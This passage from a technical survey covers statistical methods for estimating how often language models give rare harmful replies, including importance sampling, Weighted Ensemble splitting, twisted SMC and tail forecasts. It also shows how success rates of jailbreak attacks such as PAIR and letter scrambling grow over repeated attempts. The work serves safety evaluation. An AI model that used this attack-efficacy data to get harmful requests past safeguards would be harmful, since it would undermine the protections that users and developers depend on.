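| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |

In the first row, the altered model wrote none of the faulty programs that made up the direct count, and the importance sampling estimate was 60 to 80 times too low, while the extrapolation estimate was only 31% too high. In the third row, the altered model produced nearly all the kinds of failure, and importance sampling did better. For simple one-line expressions, importance sampling with the cross-entropy choice had the smallest typical error, but it needed about four times as many judged replies as extrapolation.

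A tester can't know the share in the second column without the direct count these methods are meant to replace, but a large gap between extrapolation and importance sampling is still a useful warning. Reichherzer and colleagues stress that the straight line is an empirical finding, and they have tested it only on Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### Access, judges and longer tasks

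All these methods need token probabilities from both the original and the altered model, and most need the weights to make the alteration. Developers and anyone testing an open model have this access, but an outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its replies lacks it.

A single error by the judge can badly distort an importance sampling estimate. In the example with replies A and B, a refusal has a weight of about 2, so wrongly flagging one refusal among 1,000 replies adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is twice the true probability. A judge that makes this mistake once in 10,000 refusals would affect only about one run in twenty, and the problem would not be visible in the other runs. A person can catch most of these errors by reading the flagged replies with the largest weights.

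Angell and colleagues tested only single prompts and models that don't reason separately before answering. They explain how to extend the method to reasoning models, where the weight must include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, which makes the spread of the weights much harder to control. Handing over to the original model early would limit the spread, but would also give that model more time to reason its way back to a refusal. Conversations are also difficult, because the weights multiply across turns and the tester needs a model of how the user responds.

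## Estimating rare replies by copying and regenerating text

Sampling from an altered model requires a correction at every token, and in a long reply these corrections are multiplied together. A tester can avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and choosing which partly written replies to continue. If a few of 1,000 half-written stories have started to turn nasty, the model can finish many copies of those and fewer of the rest. This is multilevel splitting applied to text, and it needs no specially designed random moves because the model finishes each copy differently.

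### Weighted Ensemble

Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim devised Weighted Ensemble in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. The method works on prefixes, which are the beginnings of replies, and gives each one a weight:

1. Start N empty replies to the same prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model add a few tokens to each.
3. Sort the resulting prefixes into bins, using some signal of how likely each is to end in failure.
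4. Give every occupied bin the same number of copies, N in total. Draw each bin's copies at random from its prefixes, with repeats and in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are nearly complete, and let the model finish them.
6. Add up the weights of the replies that count as failures.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 prefixes look likely to fail. Together they have a weight of 0.01. With two bins, these 10 prefixes get 500 copies in total, each with weight 0.01/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. If five of the copies end in failure, they contribute 10⁻⁴ to the estimate. The other 990 prefixes also get 500 copies in total, each with weight 0.99/500 ≈ 0.002.

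If promising prefixes fail 1% of the time and the others never do, the relative error of this estimate is about 56%. Naive sampling would need about 32,000 replies to match that. If one in 100,000 of the other prefixes also ends in failure, the true probability rises by only 10%, and 199 runs out of 200 contain no such failure. In the remaining run, a single failure adds 0.002 to the estimate, 18 times the true probability. The relative error rises to 137%, and the advantage over naive sampling falls from 32-fold to about fivefold. The method therefore depends on a signal that misses very few of the dangerous prefixes.

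### Why any grouping gives the right average

Let ψ be the probability that a given prefix ends in failure if the original model completes it. Nobody knows ψ, but the sum of each prefix's weight times its ψ explains why the estimate is unbiased. At the start, every reply is empty, so ψ is always the failure probability p, and the sum is p. At the end, ψ is 1 for a failure and 0 for any other reply, so the sum is the estimate.

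On average, neither intermediate step changes the total. When the model adds tokens, the average of ψ over all possible continuations equals its previous value. When the method copies prefixes, the average ψ of the copies equals the weighted average of the bin they came from, and the bin keeps its total weight. This holds for any number of replies and any choice of bins, even a random one, as long as the choice uses only the text written so far. Splitting on images, by contrast, is biased when its random moves are too slow.

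The bins do affect the variance. Liu and colleagues show that copying within a bin adds

(W²/n) × V

to the variance, where W is the bin's total weight, n is its number of copies, and V is the variance of ψ among its prefixes. If all the prefixes in a bin are equally likely to fail, V is zero and copying costs nothing. The signal therefore doesn't have to estimate ψ accurately. It only has to put prefixes with similar ψ together.

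A useless signal can make the method worse than naive sampling. If the 10 "promising" prefixes are no more dangerous than the other 990, half the effort goes to 1% of the weight, which nearly doubles the variance that this stage contributes. Adding bins doesn't necessarily help either. When every bin gets an equal share of the effort, doubling the number of bins reduces the variance only if it cuts a weighted sum of the variation within bins by more than half.

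### Signals in a half-written reply

The simplest signal is the score that defines the failure, computed on the prefix. For toxic stories, it is the toxicity classifier's score for the text so far. Liu and colleagues set bin boundaries at the median score, the top quarter, the top eighth and so on, up to the top 1/2,048, and add fixed boundaries at higher scores. These boundaries divide the most toxic prefixes finely and group the harmless majority into a few large bins.

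After only a few tokens, however, nearly all prefixes look harmless, including those that will turn toxic. The model's internal activations may be more informative at this stage, since earlier research found that they can predict whether a reply will be safe. Liu and colleagues therefore group early prefixes by how similar their activations are and switch to the score later. Changing the signal partway does not bias the estimate, and neither signal requires training.

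Weighted Ensemble never needs token probabilities, and it needs access to the inside of the model only if it uses activations. Using the score alone, an outside tester could apply it to a commercial model, provided that the model can continue a partly written reply.

Copying helps only if the model reaches the failure in stages. Suppose a model complies with a request with probability 10⁻⁴, its first token determines whether it complies, and every compliant reply is harmful. Then 90% of the time, a sample of 1,000 prefixes contains no compliant ones, so all the copies are of refusals. An altered model avoids this problem because it is more likely to comply.

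### Learning to predict the final score

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, learn the signal by training a "twist function" to estimate the expected final score from a prefix. When the final score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the ideal twist function is ψ, up to a constant factor.

At each token, the method extends every prefix and gives it the weight

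[p(token) / q(token)] × [new twist / old twist],

where p is the original model and q is the distribution that the token came from. It then draws a new set of prefixes in proportion to these weights, so promising ones multiply and others disappear. At the last token, the actual final score replaces the new twist. The estimate is the product of the average weights from all the steps.

This example reuses the 1,000 prefixes, with a twist of 0.01 for the 10 promising ones and 10⁻⁵ for the rest. For simplicity, the method copies only once, halfway through, the tokens come from the original model, and the initial twist is 1. The average weight is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and about 910 of the 1,000 copies are of promising prefixes. About nine of these copies fail, each with a final weight of 1/0.01 = 100, so the average final weight is about 0.9. The product of the two averages is 10⁻⁴, as before.

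If the twist for the promising prefixes were 0.1, ten times too high, the first average would be about ten times higher and the final weights ten times lower, so their product would still be about 10⁻⁴. Any error in the twists cancels on average because each twist appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Like a bad signal in Weighted Ensemble, bad twists increase the variance without biasing the estimate.

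But Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo follows its signal more closely than Weighted Ensemble does. It gives the 990 unpromising prefixes only 90 copies, whereas Weighted Ensemble gave them half of all copies. A failure among those 90 would have a final weight of 100,000 and push the estimate to about 100 times the true probability.

The twists can also guide the choice of tokens. The best distribution gives each possible next token a probability proportional to its original probability times the twist of the prefix it would create. If two synonyms are equally harmless, a good twist is the same for both, so this distribution keeps them in their original proportions. This avoids the build-up of small, irrelevant differences that makes an altered model's weights uneven in long replies.

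### Training on failures that hardly ever occur

Zhao and colleagues train the twists contrastively, raising their values on prefixes of replies that failed and lowering them on prefixes that the current twists favour. The objective penalises a twist for giving too little weight to any prefix that leads to failure, which should make the sampler less likely to drop such prefixes early.

Training the twists requires replies that show the failure. If failures are fairly common, naive sampling can provide them. Otherwise, the method has to generate them with partly trained twists. Yang and colleagues criticise both this method and that of Angell and colleagues for relying on samples that already show the failure, since getting those samples can itself be a rare-event problem. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and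 Lee, 2025) also finds that twists are hard to learn when the original model is unlikely to produce the target replies.

One way to get training examples is to raise the threshold in steps, as multilevel splitting does. Twists trained for mildly toxic stories can produce some that are more toxic, which can serve as examples for the next level. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which shares four authors with Weighted Ensemble, had already combined twists with levels.

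Zhao and colleagues show how a tester with one genuine failing reply can bound the failure probability p from both sides. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so averaging it over many runs gives a lower bound on log p. For an upper bound, the tester runs the sampler with the failing reply included and ensures that its prefix survives every round of copying. The average logarithm is then too high. If the two bounds are close, the sampler is working well. But the failing reply must be a random draw from the model's own failures, so a reply found by an attack doesn't qualify. If p is 10⁻⁵, naive sampling takes about 100,000 replies on average to produce a suitable one.

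### Rewriting the end of a reply

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with finished replies. They start with an ordinary reply, cut it at a random position, and let the model write a new ending. If the new reply scores higher, they keep it. If it scores lower, they keep it with probability

e^(b × (new score − old score)),

and otherwise go back to the old reply. The number b sets how strongly the procedure favours high scores. With b = 0.5, for example, a new reply that scores two points lower has a 37% chance of acceptance.

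This is a form of MCMC that chemists call transition path sampling. For replies of a fixed length, its long-run distribution is the original one "tilted" towards high scores:

p(x) × e^(b S(x)) / Z(b),

where S(x) is the score of reply x and Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model writes the new endings, so its token probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. A tester therefore needs only the replies, as with Weighted Ensemble.

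To turn tilted samples into probabilities, one has to know Z(b), the average of e^(b S(x)) under the original model. For a strong tilt, very rare replies dominate this average, so naive sampling can't measure it. But a run with a slightly weaker tilt does produce those replies, and it shows how much Z changes between the two tilts. Dorman and colleagues increase b in ten steps and combine all the runs with a method called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). It gives each sample the weight

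1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ e^(bⱼ S(x)) / Z(bⱼ)],

where αⱼ is the share of samples from run j, and it solves for all the unknown values of Z together. Ordinary samples from the original model, for which b = 0 and Z = 1, fix the scale.

They tested this on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Each reply was 100 tokens long and continued a story about a rhinoceros. They scored each reply by its log probability and by the automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the reading age a text requires. A high index is a failure of sorts for a model meant to write for small children.

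For each score, naive sampling and the tilted runs both used a little over 400 million tokens. Naive sampling produced 4.2 million replies, which give little information about events rarer than one in a few million. Its readability scores stayed within the range of the training data. The combined runs went well beyond that range and reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower. Dorman and colleagues do not give a single speed-up factor for this advantage.

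In the tails, the confidence intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those of naive sampling, but they don't include all of the error. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude, and that longer runs would help more than more runs.

Few of the replies with extreme scores were sophisticated prose. In one, the rhinoceros had a friend called "Trurururu", and the syllable "ru" then repeated dozens of times. The readability index counts characters per word, so one enormous word makes it very high. The model assigns such text a fairly high probability because once a syllable has repeated many times, another repeat is likely. Dorman and colleagues capped the index at 15, partly because these replies slowed the sampling. Nearly every new ending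 lowers an enormous score, so the procedure rejects almost all of them.

This example also shows why a tester should read the replies behind an estimate. A sampler that favors high-scoring replies will also find any that score high only because of flaws in the score.

The procedure also needs a score that changes gradually. If a judge gives 0 to every harmless reply, the scores can't guide the random walk from harmless replies toward harmful ones. In such cases, Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother substitute, such as a reward model, which grades replies on a continuous scale. Yang and colleagues got no hits with this method for events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, possibly because they lacked such a score. Cutting replies at random positions can also cause problems. If a 100-token reply begins with a refusal, only a cut in the first few tokens gives the model a chance to comply.

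### Comparison on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble with Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo and with the altered-model method of Angell and colleagues. One comparison used the toxic-story test from the previous section, in which TinyStories-33M wrote 20 tokens about a girl opening an old cabinet. A reply counted as a failure if its toxicity score was at least 3, and the naive reference value for the probability of failure was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

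Each method had a budget of 14,336 samples per run. The other two methods spent 10,240 on training or tuning and made their estimates from the remaining 4,096. Weighted Ensemble used all 14,336 for its estimate. It stopped to copy prefixes every four tokens, and the versions using activations switched to the score after eight tokens. The table shows results from 40 runs per method. Its last column gives the variance of naive sampling, with the same number of samples, divided by the method's variance, so a value above 1 means the method has lower variance than naive sampling. Liu and colleagues report this ratio only for Weighted Ensemble, but the same formula gives it for the other two.

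| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs returning zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Altered model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
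| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 3, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layers 3 and 4, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted Ensemble, average of layer 4, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The choice of signal made a large difference. With random bins, Weighted Ensemble did much worse than naive sampling, as expected from the theory. Using the score throughout was also worse than naive sampling by this measure, although its estimates were seldom zero. The best versions used activations early on, but were only about twice as efficient as naive sampling.

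The averages do not show which method is most accurate. Liu and colleagues list errors of 1.0% for one version of Weighted Ensemble, 10.5% for Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo and 34.7% for the altered model. But the reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories, so it has a standard error of about 28%. The averages over 40 runs have standard errors of about 25% of the reference value for the best version of Weighted Ensemble and about 50% for the two rival methods, so chance alone could explain these differences. The standard deviations are more informative, but a few runs with very high estimates can change them considerably. Liu and colleagues also tried many combinations of layers and switching points, and this comparison includes only a selection of them.

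Naive sampling would find no toxic stories in 84% of runs this size. A single run of any method with a useful signal would usually give a tester some to read, even if its estimate was far off.

### Comparison on harmful requests

The other test used the three requests to Llama-3.1-8B on which the altered-model method had done worse than naive sampling. They come from StrongREJECT, a standard collection of harmful requests. Of the 1,024 samples per run, the two rival methods used 768 for training or tuning. For Weighted Ensemble with activations, Liu and colleagues used the average of the last layer's activations, which had been fairly reliable on the stories. These are the averages of five runs:

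| Method | Disinformation | Hate or harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive reference (10,000 samples) | 2.59% | 3.79% | 0.25% |
| Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo | 1.18% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Altered model | 1.79% | 2.13% | 0.57% |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.77% | 2.06% | 0.40% |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations, then score | 2.23% | 3.19% | 0.31% |

Weighted Ensemble with activations came closest to the reference on all three requests, with errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. It also ran faster than the rival methods because it needs no training.

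Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful reply to the request about illegal goods. Its five runs produced 1,280 replies for the estimates, and the same number of naive samples would contain about three harmful ones on average. The 768 training samples are probably too few, because if they came from the original model, they would include only about two harmful replies to learn from.

Weighted Ensemble was more consistent than naive sampling only for the rarest of the three failures. The standard deviation between its runs was 20%, 20% and 27% of the reference value for the three requests, compared with 19%, 16% and 62% for naive runs of the same size. The reference value for the rarest failure is based on only about 25 harmful replies. Naive sampling works well at probabilities of a few per cent, so these requests do not test the method at the low probabilities where a tester would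 need it. If Llama's first few tokens determine whether it refuses, that would also limit how much copying can help.

### Changing the threshold after sampling

After a long sampling run, a developer may decide that milder replies should count as failures too. With Weighted Ensemble, the tester can keep the replies and their weights, apply the new threshold, and add up the weights again. The estimate remains unbiased because the method is valid for any choice of bins, including bins chosen for a different failure.

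Importance sampling can't always reuse its samples. The ideal proposal for the original failure produces nothing else, so it never generates the replies that the new threshold adds. A realistic proposal generates some of them, but perhaps very few. Let ρ be the share of the new failure probability that comes from the added replies, and η the share of the proposal's samples that fall among them. Liu and colleagues prove that, with N samples, the squared relative error is at least

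(ρ²/η − 1) / N.

In the children's story where lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 made failures nearly seven times as common, ρ is about 0.85. Getting the relative error down to 10% then takes at least 7,100 samples if 1% of the proposal's samples score between 3 and 5, and over 700,000 if only 0.01% do.

Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo and the altered model were the two importance sampling methods whose estimates for that story came out about 60% too low when Liu and colleagues reused the samples at a threshold of 3. Weighted Ensemble did much better in the same test. These are the errors relative to naive sampling:

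| Method | Threshold 5 | Threshold 4.5 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo | +8% | −16% | −37% | −61% |
| Altered model | +3% | −20% | −36% | −58% |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | +1% | +6% | −3% | +14% |
| Weighted Ensemble, average of layer 4, then score | −4% | +3% | −1% | −1% |

The reference values have standard errors of about 15% at a threshold of 5 and 6% at a threshold of 3, so the small differences from them mean little. The errors of the two importance sampling methods at the lower thresholds are large enough to matter.

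Switching to a different kind of failure is harder. Suppose the bins separated toxic stories from harmless ones, and the tester now wants to know how often the stories reveal someone's address. The old samples still give an unbiased estimate, but if toxicity is unrelated to whether a story reveals an address, that estimate could be noisier than one from naive sampling, as it was with random bins.

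## From single prompts to deployment and repeated attempts

The methods in the last two sections estimate the query risk of one prompt at a time. After release, a model receives millions of prompts that were not in any test set, and an attacker can send the same request many times. To forecast failures under these conditions, a tester needs to know how query risk varies across prompts as well as its average.

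### The worst of many prompts

Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with a query risk of at most τ. If n prompts arrive independently from the same distribution, all of them are at or below τ with probability F(τ)ⁿ. The chance that the worst one exceeds τ is therefore

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a query risk above 0.5. The chance of at least one such prompt among 10,000 new prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%. But a test set of 1,000 prompts would contain none about 90% of the time. A tester who estimated F directly from such a test set would get F(0.5) = 1 and forecast zero chance of a query risk above 0.5, however many new prompts there were. Forecasting the highest query risk among more prompts than the test set contains requires an assumption about how the tail of F continues.

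Extreme-value theory describes what such tails can look like. The average of many independent draws tends towards a Gaussian. Similarly, the distribution of the largest draw, after shifting and rescaling, can approach only three types, if it converges at all. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet type, and draws with a fixed upper limit usually lead to the Weibull type. The Gumbel type covers tails that fall roughly exponentially or faster, including the Gaussian's.

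The exponential case is easy to work out. Suppose a score exceeds s with probability e^(−s). The largest of n scores is then at most ln n + x with probability

(1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ ≈ exp(−e^(−x)),

which is the Gumbel distribution. Its shape does not depend on n, and ten times as many draws simply raise the largest score by about ln 10 ≈ 2.3. So the score that one draw in n exceeds, plotted against ln n, follows a straight line that a tester can extend.

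### Extending the line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this to query risk, which they call elicitation probability. A probability cannot exceed 1, so they first convert each query risk Q into the score

ψ = −ln(−ln Q),

which has no upper or lower limit. A query risk of 10⁻⁶ becomes −2.6, 0.1 becomes −0.8 and 0.9 becomes 2.3. They take the ten highest scores in the test set, fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it, and extend the line to rarer prompts.

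On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a query risk of at least 10⁻⁶ and the worst has a risk of 10⁻⁴. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 at 100 prompts to 9.2 at 1,000, and the forecast multiplies it by the same two-thirds for each further tenfold increase.

| One prompt in | −ln Q | Query risk at least |
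|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy. A language model's training loss falls as a power of the computation used, and drawing more prompts and keeping the worst resembles further optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that query risks have a Gumbel-type tail.

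To test the forecasts, they used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers forecast the highest query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the share of prompts above a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful reply when each prompt gets one reply. Their baseline fits a Gaussian to all the scores in the test set instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude:

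| Forecast | Tail fit | Gaussian baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest query risk were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

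Much of the error comes from chance in which prompts end up in the test set. Averaging forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold across many test sets cut the error from 0.8 to 0.4, but a developer usually has only one test set. The tail fit tends to err on the safer side, underestimating the highest query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence that answers the question, or of a keyword within it. Jones and colleagues could calculate these probabilities from the model's token probabilities without sampling, but a model can give the same answer in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in the reply. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor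 of 3 when the highest risk in the test set was used as the forecast. With so few replies per prompt, this test could only measure query risks of around 1% or more.

### New wordings of the same requests

Angell and colleagues used their altered models to estimate query risks for whole replies, so they could forecast without a stand-in sentence. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 prompts, and split them at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. They estimated F(τ) as the share of evaluation prompts whose query risk was at or below τ, without fitting a tail, and report that their forecasts were reliable at several thresholds.

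This works only up to the highest query risk in the evaluation set. With about 2,300 evaluation prompts, a single one above τ gives a forecast of a 90% chance that at least one of 5,400 new prompts will exceed τ, while none above τ gives a forecast of zero. The split also makes the task easier than a real deployment, because nearly every request has some version in the evaluation set. If each rewording had a 30% chance of landing there, the chance that all 25 versions of a request missed it would be 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,000. The test therefore covers new wordings of familiar requests and provides little evidence about new requests.

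Rewording a request can greatly raise its risk, as it did for the request whose risk rose from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. To check that such jumps were real, Angell and colleagues took 100 requests, paired each with its rewording that had the highest estimated risk, and sampled 100 fresh replies to each version. Between the original wordings and the rewordings, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

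The fresh replies matter because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a query risk of 0.001, and a tester samples 1,000 replies to each. The prompts will average one harmful reply each, but the prompt with the most will probably get five or six. The estimates appear to have a tail even though the true risks are all equal, and a line fitted to the top ten estimates would extrapolate this noise to larger numbers of prompts.

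### Many attempts at one request

For a prompt with query risk Q, the chance of at least one harmful reply in N tries is 1 − (1 − Q)^N. The success rate of a set of prompts after N tries is the average of this chance over the set, which depends on more than the average of Q.

For a given average query risk, any variation between prompts lowers the success rate of repeated tries, because extra tries are wasted on prompts that have already succeeded. With an average risk of 0.01 and N = 100, the success rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% if every prompt has a risk of 0.01, but only ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43% if half the prompts have a risk of 0.02 and the other half zero. With more tries, the first rate approaches 100%, while the second can never exceed 50%. If an attacker instead picks a new prompt at random for every try, only the average matters, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is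 63% in both cases.

In Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling test, the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully rose from 1.6% to 74%. The share rose similarly for other models, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.1-8B also overtook Qwen2.5-7B, answering fewer requests harmfully with few samples but more after about 1,000 samples per request.

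### A power law for repeated attempts

To predict the success rate at large N from a small number of tries, one needs a model of how Q varies. A common choice for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution, whose density is

q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β set the shape and B(α, β) makes the total probability 1. Its average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many prompts have a query risk close to zero.

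The share of prompts still unbroken after N tries is the average of (1 − Q)^N. Multiplying the density by (1 − q)^N only changes its second exponent, so the integral is another Beta function:

B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N the last ratio is approximately N^(−α), so

success rate ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

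The exponent comes from the shape of the Beta density near zero. After N tries, the unbroken prompts are mostly those with a query risk q below about 1/N. The density near zero is proportional to q^(α−1), so the share of prompts below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α).

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method called SABER. They make n tries per request, fit α and β to the numbers of successes, and extend the measured result with

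unbroken after N ≈ unbroken after n × (n/N)^α.

If α is 0.37 and 25% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries, for instance, about 11% should remain after 1,000.

The evaluation of SABER used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack, model and judge (three attacks, two models and two judges). Each try used a new adversarial prompt and a new reply, so Q here describes a request under a given attack. Each request was tried 10,000 times to establish the true rates, but only 100 of those tries were used to forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − Q)^N was off by 12.04 points, because it assigns zero risk to a request with no successes in 100 tries. A request with a true risk of 0.001 per try has a 90% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but a 63% chance of at least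 one in 1,000.

SABER's largest error was about 6 percentage points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues note that its remaining errors are more often underestimates.

The fitted exponents also explain why one attack can overtake another as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, the ADV-LLM attack had α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, for an average success rate of 27% per try. An attack that randomly scrambles and recapitalises letters had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, for an average of 15%. By the 15th try, the scrambling attack had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

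The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the others, too many requests almost never or almost always succeeded. More seriously, the Beta model implies that every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues suggest assuming that a share π of requests is unbreakable, which limits the success rate to 1 − π. But 100 tries can hardly distinguish a risk of zero from one of 10⁻⁵. For the letter-scrambling attack, the power law predicts that only 0.6% of requests would remain unbroken after a million tries. If 5% of requests are unbreakable, that forecast is far too low, even though the one at 1,000 tries was nearly right.

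The judge's errors also accumulate over many attempts. Comparing SABER's forecasts with the measured rates can't reveal these errors, because both depend on the same judge.

### Hostile users among ordinary ones

Most of a model's users are not attacking it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate the rate of policy violations when a fraction η of users is hostile. They assume that the others almost never cause a violation, so the overall rate is approximately

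η × J,

where J is the violation rate among hostile users. In their tests the hostile users run PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites a request over up to 20 turns. PAIR succeeds in 5% to 25% of cases, so if one user in 1,000 is hostile, the overall rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

SCARCE estimates this rate with Subset Simulation, a form of multilevel splitting:

1. Put each reply through Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that also acts as the judge, and record its internal activations.
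2. Compress the activations to 64 numbers, and use the position along a chosen direction as the score. The direction that worked best was the one along which the data vary most.
3. Use splitting to estimate P(A), the probability that the score exceeds a cutoff.
4. Correct for the difference between a high score and a real violation.

The correction uses labelled examples to measure the precision, which is the share of high-scoring replies that are violations, and the recall, which is the share of violations that score high:

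P(violation) = P(A) × precision / recall.

If P(A) is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, the precision 0.8 and the recall 0.25, the violation rate is 8 × 10⁻⁵.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the target and η between 0.001 and 0.1, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values are uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% measures agreement between two calculations rather than accuracy. The test is also easier than the small probabilities make it look, because the event is rare only because of η, which the tester chooses. Each reference value is PAIR's measured success rate multiplied by η, so anyone with the labelled attacks needed for step 4 can calculate it by counting the successes, without any splitting.

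The correction did not carry over to another attack. On jailbreaks in the style of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, with η = 0.001, the precision and recall measured on PAIR gave an estimate 42% too low. Wang and colleagues reduced the error to 3% by measuring both again on the new attack. The method is also very sensitive to harmless replies with high scores. When only one user in 1,000 is hostile, the estimate doubles if harmless replies to ordinary users cross the cutoff a thousandth as often as replies to hostile users.

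SCARCE guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate of P(A) is at most 20 times the true probability, even if the tester stops the run early. This holds provided that the estimate at each level is not too high on average. The guarantee limits only overestimates, but a developer worried about missed failures needs a limit on underestimates.

### When deployment differs from the test

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test set. Small departures from that distribution can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose one test prompt in a million is dangerous, meaning its query risk is above 0.5, but 0.1% of real prompts come from a shared collection of jailbreaks, and one in ten of those is dangerous. The share of dangerous prompts is then about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the forecast, and the chance of at least one among 10,000 prompts rises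 from 1% to 63%.

Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release and updating the forecast with the prompts that arrive after launch. This would catch a gradual change in what users ask, but attackers may change their prompts as soon as they learn what works.

Prompts also arrive in clusters. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, 7,725 independent prompts almost certainly include at least one dangerous prompt, but the same number made up of 309 independent prompts repeated 25 times each includes one only 27% of the time. Repeated tries are independent when a tester samples from a fixed model, but a real attacker learns from refusals and can change the wording, which raises the chance of success on later tries. A provider that blocks accounts after repeated refusals lowers that chance.

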